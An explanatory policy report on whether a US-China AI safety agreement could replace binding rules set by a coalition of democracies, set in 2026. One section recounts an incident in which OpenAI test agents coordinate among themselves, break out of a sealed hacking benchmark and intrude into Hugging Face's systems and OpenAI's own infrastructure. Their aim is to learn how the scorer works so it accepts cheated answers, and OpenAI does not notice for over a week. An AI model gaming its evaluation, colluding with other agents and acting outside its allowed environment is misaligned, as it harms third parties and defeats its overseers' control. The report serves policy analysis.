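# Can a US-China AI safety agreement replace binding AI rules made by a coalition of democracies?

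## The question and the terms it uses

International AI governance is the attempt to hold the companies that build the most capable AI systems to common safety rules, although those companies are in different countries and no single authority governs them all. One approach is an agreement between the United States and China, whose companies lead the field, on shared testing, risk standards and accident reporting. A competing approach is a coalition of democratic states, with or without the United States, that adopts common rules, attaches legal penalties to them and enforces them through its control over the markets, chips and models that AI companies need. This report asks whether a US-China agreement could make the coalition's rules unnecessary. The answer depends largely on what "agreement" means, because officials and newspapers use the word for anything from a remark at a summit to a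 ratified treaty.

### Frontier models and their makers

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from its parameters, a very large set of numbers that developers adjust by training the program on data. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. The models that meet this definition change as the technology improves, which makes it awkward to use in law. Some lawmakers have therefore set thresholds based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A company can estimate that number before training starts, but it is only a proxy for danger because better methods can achieve the same capability with less compute.

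China is the only country besides the United States with "genuine frontier capability", according to The Indian Express' opinion piece *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. American developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Chinese developers include Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), American companies use large amounts of computing power to advance capability and mostly keep their models closed, while Chinese companies seek wide adoption of cheaper, open models. US-led export controls (legal limits on selling goods or technology abroad) keep the most advanced AI chips from Chinese companies.

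An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the trained parameters, so anyone can run it without the developer's consent. A government can order a company to switch off a closed model, but it cannot recall the copies of an open-weight one. Rules for open-weight models therefore have to take effect before publication. This is one reason both proposals strongly emphasise pre-deployment testing, which checks a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before its release.

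The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists dangers that concern both governments, including attacks on infrastructure by hackers, help with biological weapons and AI agents that escape control. (An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser.) All of these dangers can cross borders. A model that can find flaws in software can find them in any connected machine, and hospitals and power companies in many countries run the same software. A model that coaches an amateur through making a pathogen endangers people far from both the amateur and the model's developer. An agent outside its operators' control could act anywhere on the internet. The people at risk may therefore live under a government with no authority over the company responsible.

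The evidence for these dangers is uneven. AI help with biological weapons is still a predicted danger, but one well-documented event in the summer of 2026 involved both a cyberattack and loss of control.

### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face, an American company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an intruder had broken into part of its internal systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, with no sign of tampering in the public models. The attacker's log held more than 17,000 events. The company concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents had run the intrusion from beginning to end, but it did not know which model powered the agents or who had launched them. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

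The agents belonged to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On 21 July, OpenAI took responsibility for what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). It had been testing two models, an internal research prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol, on a hacking test called ExploitGym in an environment meant to be sealed. Some of the tasks may have been impossible.

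The fullest account of the agents' actions comes from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofit research organisations that OpenAI invited to investigate. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents found one another on an improvised message board and exchanged some 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them later joined the attack (exactly 688, according to Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους*). By then the agents could already produce answers to the test by cheating. In their reasoning logs, the most common motive for attacking Hugging Face was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into accepting those answers. Newsbeast adds that many agents acknowledged in their messages that the attack was outside the test but joined anyway.

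For the question of international agreements, the dates matter more than the numbers, because Hugging Face, the victim, knew of the attack before OpenAI, the developer, did. The attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. On 17 July, a day after the public disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had touched its data. By Forlini's account, a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 19 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that the intruder was its own.

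If the victim had been a Chinese power company, OpenAI would have had nothing to tell Washington for a week. An incident channel, an agreed line through which governments tell each other of serious AI accidents or attacks, would not have helped during that time, because it can carry only what the sender knows. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, says neither government has a clear way to assure the other that such an intrusion is not a deliberate attack. The problem did not arise in July, because both companies are American. But it is no longer hypothetical. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents also hacked into an Australian government data portal, and Newsbeast mentions comparable incidents with models from Anthropic and China's Moonshot AI.

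The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* sets out the inquiry's own limits. OpenAI dictated the terms, confined the outside researchers to one week of a two-month episode and gave them six days in its offices. The agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure fell outside that scope, though Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, thought it was probably the more important part. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, complained that reporting such incidents in the United States was still voluntary. That is true under federal law, but some states have passed their own reporting requirements.

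American and Chinese models can both be involved in the same incident. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, their safeguards blocked the work because the material looked like hacking. The company then ran GLM-5.2, which Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) identifies as a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. This allowed an American company to reconstruct an attack by American agents using a Chinese model, without needing anyone's permission.

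### Four kinds of commitment

Governments can make promises to each other about AI in several forms, whereas a statute is an order to people and companies.

| Form | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Oral understanding | As a rule nobody in law; the leaders, politically | Protest, lost trust, and often a quarrel over what the leaders said |
| Political declaration | The signatory governments, politically | Public criticism; partners may stop cooperating |
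| Treaty | The states that consent to it, under international law | The other side may suspend or end the treaty, claim reparation or take lawful countermeasures |
| Domestic statute | The people and companies within its scope | Fines, court orders or a ban on sales |

An oral commitment can sometimes be legally binding. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), the main code on the subject, covers only written agreements but leaves open that unwritten ones may have legal force. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled that Norway was bound by an assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given a Danish diplomat in conversation. Such cases are rare. They depend on whether the speaker meant to accept an obligation, and proof is hard when each side has its own account of what was said.

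For example, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's word for AI). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both countries' accounts. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, spoke of barring autonomous AI from major military actions, while the Chinese news agency reported that Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control, which is a broader and vaguer aim. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

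A political declaration at least gives its signatories an agreed text. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains, pledging to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). A signatory that did little would face its partners' displeasure, and that pressure can be useful. An opinion piece in The Indian Express argues that the eleven voluntary norms for state conduct in cyberspace, which a group of UN experts produced in 2015, built habits of consultation and a common language even without enforcement. It concedes that the process took a decade.

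A treaty is an agreement that states intend to be legally binding, whatever its title. Under the US Constitution, a "treaty" needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, whereas the president can conclude an "executive agreement" without that vote. International law does not make this distinction, and both forms bind the United States to the other party. If one party to a two-party treaty seriously breaches it, the Vienna Convention allows the other to suspend or terminate it. Getting a court ruling is harder, because the International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have consented to its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China has given general consent.

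A treaty on AI would bind the states that sign it without necessarily binding the companies that build AI. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court accepted that an international judgment obliged the United States to review the convictions of certain Mexican prisoners. It still held that Texas courts need not comply, because Congress had passed no law to give the judgment domestic effect and the president could not do so by memorandum. Some treaty provisions do apply directly in American courts, but a promise to "establish pre-deployment testing" is unlikely to, since someone must still decide which models to test, who tests them and what the penalty is.

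An agreement between Washington and Beijing would bind OpenAI or Moonshot AI only through domestic law. In the United States, that means an act of Congress or an executive order based on powers Congress has already granted. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute, to require reports from companies that trained models with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, on his first day back in office. China's government can use ministerial regulations as well as statutes. It has rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI but no comprehensive AI law, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

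A coalition of democracies would start with binding rules, which carry a legal penalty if broken, unlike a voluntary pledge. Its members would write common requirements into their own statutes. They could then apply them to foreign developers through a market-access condition, which allows a product to be sold in a territory only if its maker meets stated requirements.

### Five tests of substitution

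A US-China agreement can replace coalition rules if it serves their purpose well enough to make them unnecessary. An agreement that falls short of this can still be well worth having. No treaty or statute sets a standard for this comparison, but five questions follow from what safety rules are meant to achieve.

1. Does the arrangement bind the developers that matter? They are the frontier developers of both countries and any newcomers who catch up. A government's promise passes only in so far as it becomes a duty for those companies.

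2. Does it cover the same risks? The understanding on military decisions, even if both armies kept it perfectly, would do nothing about an amateur with a pathogen. A dialogue may have every danger on its agenda and regulate none, so what counts here is duties.

3. Can breaches be detected? This is the matter of verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. The July breach sets a discouraging baseline: OpenAI overlooked the conduct of its own agents, and outside investigators saw what the company chose to let them see.

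4. Do breaches cost the violator something? The cost may be a fine, lost sales, a stop to chip deliveries or retaliation by the other state. It has to exceed what the violator gains by cheating, and in a race for a valuable technology that gain may be large.

5. Does it reach third countries and outlast changes of government? A treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it, while open-weight models travel everywhere. As for endurance, the fate of the Biden order shows how little a rule is worth to other countries when one signature can remove it.

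A coalition of democracies would also have limited authority over AI developers. Without the United States, it would have home jurisdiction over almost none of today's frontier developers and would depend on their wanting to sell in its territory. With the United States, it would still lack direct power over Chinese companies that sell elsewhere. Both arrangements are therefore incomplete, and a US-China agreement that could not replace the coalition's rules might still make up for some of their weaknesses.

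### The position in December 2026

Neither proposal exists in binding form. In September, Trump and Xi agreed on an incident channel and a regular AI dialogue. In mid-November the channel was not yet operational, according to a Reuters report carried by VOA. The two sides had confirmed another round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet UDN. But in December The Free Press Journal still described the status of both the dialogue and the channel as unclear, and a senior Chinese expert, Gong Ke, was urging the two governments to align their definitions of an AI accident. Domestically, the United States relies on a voluntary accord between the White House and the leading companies, while the European Union has a binding law, the AI Act. Twenty countries and the EU have signed a call to keep AI under human control, possibly with a global oversight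 body, but the United States and China did not sign. Most of the signatories that The Indian Express names are middle powers, meaning states other than the United States and China with enough economic or technical weight to matter in AI.

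## The two proposals and what each would need

Neither arrangement exists yet, so a comparison has to start from what their advocates propose, and the advocates on each side disagree among themselves. Some supporters of a US-China agreement want tests that a model must pass before release, while others want regular meetings of experts and no commitments. Supporters of a coalition disagree over whether the United States should lead it or be one of the countries it pressures.

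### The case for a US-China agreement

The basic argument for a US-China agreement is that both countries face the same accidents. Neither government gains from an AI disaster on the other's territory, and both fear that criminals or terrorists could get capable models. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, is among those who want the two governments to work together on AI safety.

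A second argument is that there are still few companies to regulate. Charlie Andrade, an undergraduate at the University of Kansas, makes this argument in *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a runner-up in an essay contest run by China Focus, a blog at the University of California San Diego. Andrade argues that American tariffs and export controls failed to pull companies out of China because thousands of firms had strong reasons to get round them. China's share of direct US imports fell by eight percentage points between 2017 and 2024, but total imports kept rising as firms bought from Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan instead. By contrast, about two dozen organisations in the two countries develop frontier AI, and their governments could summon the chief executives by name. Andrade expects this advantage to shrink as companies sell abroad and publish more open-weight models.

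The count is plausible. Andrade also claims that most of these laboratories depend closely on the state, which fits Chinese companies better than American ones. One of the essay's own examples is evidence against the claim, since the Pentagon banned Anthropic's Claude models after the company insisted on guarantees about their military use.

The most complete plan for the talks, and also the most modest, is in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. It proposes that government experts from both countries meet often and compare their methods of testing models and reducing the dangers they find. Its initial list of risks is: help with cyberattacks; help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons; and errors such as faulty code that could do catastrophic harm to critical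 infrastructure. Each side might also promise to contact the other between meetings when something urgent happens.

MacCarthy and Schonander borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Each government adopts safety measures because it thinks they are sensible, not in exchange for concessions. Their precedent is the 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, without either leader making his own restraint conditional on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander do not want the talks to aim for a treaty, or even shared norms. Limits on releasing models might come later, once the two sides trust each other more.

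Other advocates want more. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, favours agreements that would put some limits on China's AI development and modest limits on American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo proposes a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on issues such as AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander consider both ideas too ambitious for the next round of talks. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, would go further and restrict the training of advanced models.

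MacCarthy himself published a bolder plan on the same day in July, *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026). Under this plan, a neutral technical body would set standards for the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Authorised auditors would test every model against those standards before release and certify the ones that passed. To cover Chinese open-weight models, the United States would require distributors such as cloud providers, GitHub and Hugging Face to host only certified models. China could build a similar system or rely on the American certificates.

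His main argument for it is commercial. He expects each country to ban the other's models unless it has some assurance that they are safe, at a considerable cost to American business. Airbnb, DoorDash and the legal software company Harvey use Chinese models, and one analyst estimates that Chinese open models account for more than a third of enterprise use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

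MacCarthy describes a market-access condition under American law. China's cooperation would make it less confrontational and probably cheaper to run, but the United States could adopt it without asking China, and so could the European Union. It also has a gap, because a user who could not get an uncertified model from Hugging Face might still download it from a host in another country.

Andrade's essay in China Focus is more specific about what the two governments should promise. It proposes three red lines: no AI system should improve itself without express human approval, help to design weapons of mass destruction, or be able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously. Developers would test each frontier model against agreed benchmarks for these dangers before releasing it. Engineers from both countries already sit on SC 42, a joint committee of two international standards bodies, where they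 could work out how to measure dangerous capabilities. Andrade also wants a notification channel for incidents involving AI in military command systems, modeled on the Cold War hotlines.

Whether a model crosses the third red line depends on how "able to" is defined. If it refers to raw capability, OpenAI's agents crossed the line in July, and a strict reading would have kept their models off the market. If it refers to a model's behaviour with its safeguards switched on, the result depends on how hard the testers try to defeat the safeguards. Andrade leaves such definitions to two bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department and the China AI Safety and Development Association. In setting the definitions, they would be negotiating over which products each country's companies may sell.

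### What a US-China agreement would need

The two governments would have to decide which systems the agreement covers. Capability tests identify dangerous systems more accurately than a training compute threshold, but both governments would have to accept the same tests. The authors agree that the agreement should cover cyberattacks and biological weapons, but disagree about what else to include.

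Open-weight models are the hardest part of the definition. Almost all Chinese models are open, and MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see any pressure to restrict them as an attempt to hold back a competitor. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also encourages open models. An agreement that exempted them would leave out most of China's industry, and one that restricted them would go against declared US policy and the commercial strategy of Chinese companies. This may become less of an obstacle, since MacCarthy reports that China is moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed.

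An agreement also needs leaders who want it and officials who can carry it out. MacCarthy and Schonander ask both sides to send senior officials with technical experts, which did not happen at a 2024 meeting in Geneva. They would keep three subjects off the agenda: export controls, China's policy on open models and Chinese access to American models. McGuire, who favours tighter chip controls, agrees that safety talks can proceed alongside them. Washington may find it easier than Beijing to keep chips out of the talks, since Chinese negotiators have an obvious reason to ask for chips in return for any real restraint.

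David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that the United States could not verify China's compliance. The strength of this objection depends on what the two sides promise. It is weak against an exchange of test methods, because there is hardly anything to comply with. If China learned a better way to test whether AI models help users with pathogens and failed to use it, the United States would lose very little, provided the method was safe to share. The objection is much stronger against a red line or a limit on training, where one side could gain by cheating while the other kept its word.

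This makes it hard for the agreement to replace binding rules. Any version that would change how developers behave needs checks inside a rival's laboratories and data centres, or a technical substitute for those checks. The versions that need no verification only ask each government to do what it would do anyway. Sacks's objection also applies to both countries, because Beijing has no better view of American companies than Washington has of Chinese ones, and OpenAI took more than a week in July to discover what its own agents were doing.

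Finally, each government would have to turn its promises into duties for companies. China may be better placed to do this. It already reviews AI systems before release to control their content, and MacCarthy thinks it could easily adapt that system to safety. The United States has used export controls as a makeshift licence. In June 2026, as MacCarthy and Schonander recount, the government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its Fable and Mythos models, and the company withdrew Fable from the public. The government later lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. The episode shows that the US government can stop a release within days. But export-control law governs foreign access to a technology, so it would be an odd basis for a promise to test models that are also dangerous at home.

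### A coalition led by the United States

The idea of using access to chips to support safety rules is older than the current debate. "Chips for Peace", a plan published in Lawfare, an American journal of law and national security, has three parts. Member states would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI widely, and use export controls on chips and cloud computing to stop outsiders from undercutting the arrangement. The plan relies on the threat of losing access to chips and data centres.

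Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has since become the best-known advocate of such a coalition. He has a commercial interest in the rules he proposes, because chip controls hold back his Chinese competitors and a large company can afford mandatory testing more easily than a new one can. However, the same rules would allow a government to block Anthropic's products. His interest is a reason to examine the proposals closely, but it does not determine whether they would work.

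*Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's essay of June 2026, begins with domestic law. He argues that the transparency laws his company used to support are no longer enough, and he proposes rules based on those for aviation. Qualified outsiders would have to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. He would limit this power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Developers would also have to guard their models against theft and report serious incidents promptly.

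The international part extends these rules to a coalition of democracies. Members would adopt compatible safety standards, so that companies would not have to satisfy a different regulator in every country. They would share chips and chip-making machines freely with each other and deny both to adversaries. They would also defend one another with AI, coordinate their economic policies and refuse to use AI for repression. American chip controls and Pax Silica, a US-led grouping on AI supply chains, already provide part of this, although neither makes supply depend on a safety test.

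Combining these aims weakens the scheme as a safety measure. A sanction works best when the target can escape it by obeying the rule. Under Amodei's plan, a Chinese developer that passed every safety test would still get no advanced chips unless its government joined the coalition, which would require giving up AI-powered repression. Chinese companies would therefore have little to gain from meeting the coalition's safety standards. The restriction is consistent with Amodei's purpose, which includes keeping authoritarian states behind in AI. Anthropic takes the same position in a company paper on the year 2028 and credits export controls with protecting the democracies' lead in computing power.

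Amodei took the idea to the G7 summit in Évian, France. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) relays a CNBC report, based on an unnamed source, that he told heads of state at a private lunch on 17 June that they should cooperate on access to frontier models and on trade in chips, without China. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also spoke at the lunch. In remarks released by OpenAI, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an international forum with "globally accepted standards for testing", wording that does not exclude China. Reports nevertheless presented him and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind as united behind an American-led coalition. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, reportedly agreed that the United States could take a leading role on standards.

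Five days earlier, Washington had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, when European and Canadian officials were already worried about an American "kill switch". The order gave prospective members a good reason to doubt that a US-led coalition would treat them as partners. MacCarthy argues that other countries will likewise hesitate to give up Chinese models if they can lose access to American ones overnight for undisclosed reasons.

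After the Hugging Face breach, Amodei's proposals changed in emphasis. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September, argues that developers must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He gives two reasons. AI systems have begun to speed up the building of their successors, and a swarm as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could, he fears, take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. His plan has three steps:

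1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators access like that of an employee, so that they can check how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Anthropic committed itself to this step on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise stand in the way.
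3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as this is possible and with due regard to the difficulty of verifying compliance.

China, which the June essay treats mainly as a rival to contain, thus also becomes a possible partner. Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), restates the last step as coordination with China on AI safety while the United States holds firm on export controls. Amodei welcomes the planned incident hotline between the two governments. The essay also outlines American legislation with five elements: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent fully self-directed AI improvement, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole.

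In Amodei's view, an agreement with China would add to binding rules at home. He also has a strategic reason for keeping the chip controls. He insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, so he accepts a slower American pace only while the American lead lasts, and he believes chip controls help preserve that lead. Beijing could reasonably see the same policy as a request that China slow down while it is behind.

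### A coalition without the United States

Other advocates start from distrust of both great powers. In February 2026 a Mint column, *With China and the US locked in an AI race, middle powers*, called hopes of real US-China collaboration on safety increasingly a fantasy, because each country uses the other's progress as an excuse not to slow down. The agreement on an incident channel seven months later suggests that the column was too pessimistic about talks, but its pessimism about restraint may still be justified, since neither government has yet accepted a limit on its own developers.

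The Canadian technology outlet BetaKit heard similar views in June at a meeting of AI policy experts in Ottawa, whose rules forbade naming the speakers. *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that one participant had found staff at American AI companies who did not consider their own government a reliable partner and so hoped that middle powers would act. Another participant, an adviser, said that "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in AI development, because Canada lacks the chips to back up the demand, and concluded that Canada needed partners.

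PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a Project Syndicate commentary in which Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr propose that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union agree on AI safety requirements. These would include pre-deployment testing and independent audits, and developers would have to meet them to gain access to the countries' combined markets. A developer that refused would lose customers in all of these countries, whereas a single country acting alone might just lose access to the product. The governments would also pool money for safety research, share testing facilities and set up a common system for reporting incidents. LaForge and Orr want a joint agenda ready for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, and they hope the pressure will lead the United States and China to adopt stronger safeguards.

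The plan depends on whether developers would rather comply than leave the coalition's market. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that it is unrealistic to seek leverage over the two great powers. He thinks safety advocates in middle powers should work on making the use of AI go well in their own countries, where they can achieve something. If he is right, making market access conditional on compliance would mostly deprive the coalition's own citizens of the best models. LaForge and Orr, by contrast, think the combined market is too valuable for developers to abandon. The answer probably differs between companies, since one with many paying customers in Europe and Asia has more to lose by leaving than one that gives its models away.

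No group of states has yet adopted their plan. The closest thing to a constituency for it is "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched on 21 September 2026 during the UN General Assembly. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three demands:

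1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory pre-deployment testing and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when models cross agreed thresholds of capability.

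The signatories do not say who would make the testing mandatory or what would happen to a company that refused, and they do not mention market access. The Call is a political declaration in support of binding rules. As Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out, it is not itself binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds.

The number of supporters has grown, and early press reports counted them differently. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) reported 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch. Two were from Finland, and one, Ursula von der Leyen, signed as president of the European Commission. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission. By the end of October, PYMNTS put the figure at more than 30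 political leaders.

The countries that did not sign matter more for a market coalition. Stanciuc lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as absent, and DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* adds Italy and Poland. Of the markets LaForge and Orr have in mind, only South Africa and eight EU member states, including Germany and Spain, had signed at the launch. Von der Leyen's signature does not commit the other EU members. Some of the absent countries may have other plans. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency.

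Stubb told Politico, according to DCNews, that guardrails would serve both China and the United States, and neither he nor Støre presents their initiative as a bloc against those countries. Stubb would like a UN agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, but he is open to other forms so that nobody rejects the idea merely because of the UN label. Støre makes the same comparison in Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), and he also hopes the smaller G7 and G20 will take up the subject.

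Some critics of the Call want stronger action sooner. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He would rather the EU and the United States enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions. His objection applies as much to a new US-China agreement as to a new UN agency.

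### Verification, legitimacy and membership

Jordan Ryan makes the most direct criticism of the coalition in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), written for the Toda Peace Institute a few days before the G7 lunch. He accepts Amodei's case for binding regulation at home but rejects the international part of his proposal. Ryan argues that because the dangers cross borders, inspectors need access to the countries where the risk arises, including unfriendly ones, and a coalition limited to friendly countries can't provide it. He also argues that states are more likely to obey rules they helped to write. Amodei's essay mentions developing countries chiefly as recipients of benefits, although many of them have weak health systems and poor cyber defences and would suffer early in a crisis.

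Rebecca Finlay, who heads the nonprofit Partnership on AI, had a similar reaction to the lunch in Évian. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), she contrasts the lunch, attended by heads of state and technology executives, with the UN's scientific panel on AI, which all 193 member states established.

Amodei's essay contains a partial reply. He wants the coalition to begin with like-minded democracies and then admit countries that are "less naturally aligned" but willing to meet its standards, ideally until it includes the whole world. Each member would remain sovereign. Ryan objects that this passage makes universal participation a distant hope. Amodei's plan does help with legitimacy, since a coalition that any country can join by meeting published conditions is easier to defend than a closed one, but later members would still be accepting rules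 that others had written. It helps with verification only if China joins, which the entry conditions make unlikely.

Ryan's own remedy has a similar weakness, because he does not explain why Washington or Beijing would submit to the international body he proposes. He wants a broadly legitimate body to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. He also wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verification, the most exposed states to help set the standards, and arms-control veterans to design checks that work between rivals. He and Støre invoke the nuclear precedent, but the IAEA's full safeguards apply to states without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only at sites they choose to offer. Under an AI agency built on the same lines, the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, could limit inspections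 in the same way.

The word "democracies" also raises a problem about membership. The launch signatories of the Call include the foreign ministers of Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, both hereditary monarchies, and the president of Kazakhstan, which few scholars would class as a democracy. Türkiye's foreign minister also signed, and observers disagree about how democratic that country still is. Whether members are democracies hardly matters if the purpose is to reduce accidents, because a test for dangerous capabilities works the same way in any political system, but it matters a great deal if members are to share advanced chips and military AI, as Amodei wants, or if the coalition claims authority because its members are democracies.

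The criteria for membership differ. Amodei looks first at political values and then at a government's readiness to meet the coalition's standards. LaForge and Orr choose countries, which they call middle powers, for their economic and diplomatic weight. The Call is open to any leader willing to sign. A stricter test of democracy would give a coalition clearer principles but a smaller market. A UN institution would leave out Taiwan, a democracy that makes most of the world's advanced chips but has no seat at the UN.

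### What each arrangement requires, and in what order

The US-China proposals fall into two groups, and so do the coalition proposals. The table sets out what each would require in practice.

| | US-China technical exchange | US-China agreement with release tests | Coalition with the United States | Coalition without the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms to settle | A short list of risks and a way to compare test methods | The models covered, the danger thresholds and the result of failing a test | Common tests, conditions of membership and rules on sharing chips | Common tests and conditions of sale |
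| Consent needed | Both governments | Both governments, and Congress if the American rules are to last | Congress and the allies that supply chips and chip-making machines | Lawmakers in several large markets, some of whose leaders have not signed the Call |
| Means of checking | What each side chooses to disclose | Access to a rival's developers and data centres, or a technical alternative | Evaluators inside members' companies and tests of foreign models on sale | Access to models that American and Chinese companies control |
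| Penalty for a breach | None beyond lost trust | Domestic penalties in both countries; suspension of the agreement | Blocked releases and loss of chips | Exclusion from the combined market |
| Main weakness | It may change little | Neither side can easily verify the other | Members depend on Washington, and Chinese companies can sell elsewhere | Developers may prefer to leave |

None of these advocates proposes a US-China agreement as a replacement for rules among democracies. MacCarthy and Schonander would start the US-China exchange now and handle any US-led coalition separately, because they want the exchange to stay out of regulation altogether. Amodei puts the companies' own commitments first, coordination among democracies second and China last, though he says the steps need not follow strictly in that order. LaForge and Orr would have the middle powers act first, partly to influence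 the two great powers.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines for periods of rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare verification measures. At the same time, countries with national AI institutes would develop guidelines for automated AI research and the technical capacity to verify an agreement. This work would be useful for both a US-China agreement and a coalition, so governments could begin it before choosing between them.

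## Theory: when rivals keep agreements and when outsiders obey a coalition

A government that signs an AI agreement with a rival risks the rival breaking it. A company that faces a coalition's AI rules decides whether access to the coalition's customers is worth the cost of obeying the rules. Political scientists have studied broken agreements between rivals mainly through arms control, and economists have studied pressure on outsiders mainly through climate policy and trade. Their models leave out much, but they show which facts each arrangement depends on.

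### A race between two governments

Suppose two governments, A and B, can each either restrain their frontier developers or let them race. Each government has a payoff for each outcome, a number that stands for everything it cares about, such as security, income and avoiding accidents. The payoffs here are illustrative. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B restrains | B races |
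|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 6, 6 | 0, 9 |
| **A races** | 9, 0 | 2, 2 |

A gets more by racing whatever B does. It gets 9 instead of 6 if B restrains itself, and 2 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 6 each would get if both restrained themselves. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise alone does not solve it, because each side still gains by breaking its word.

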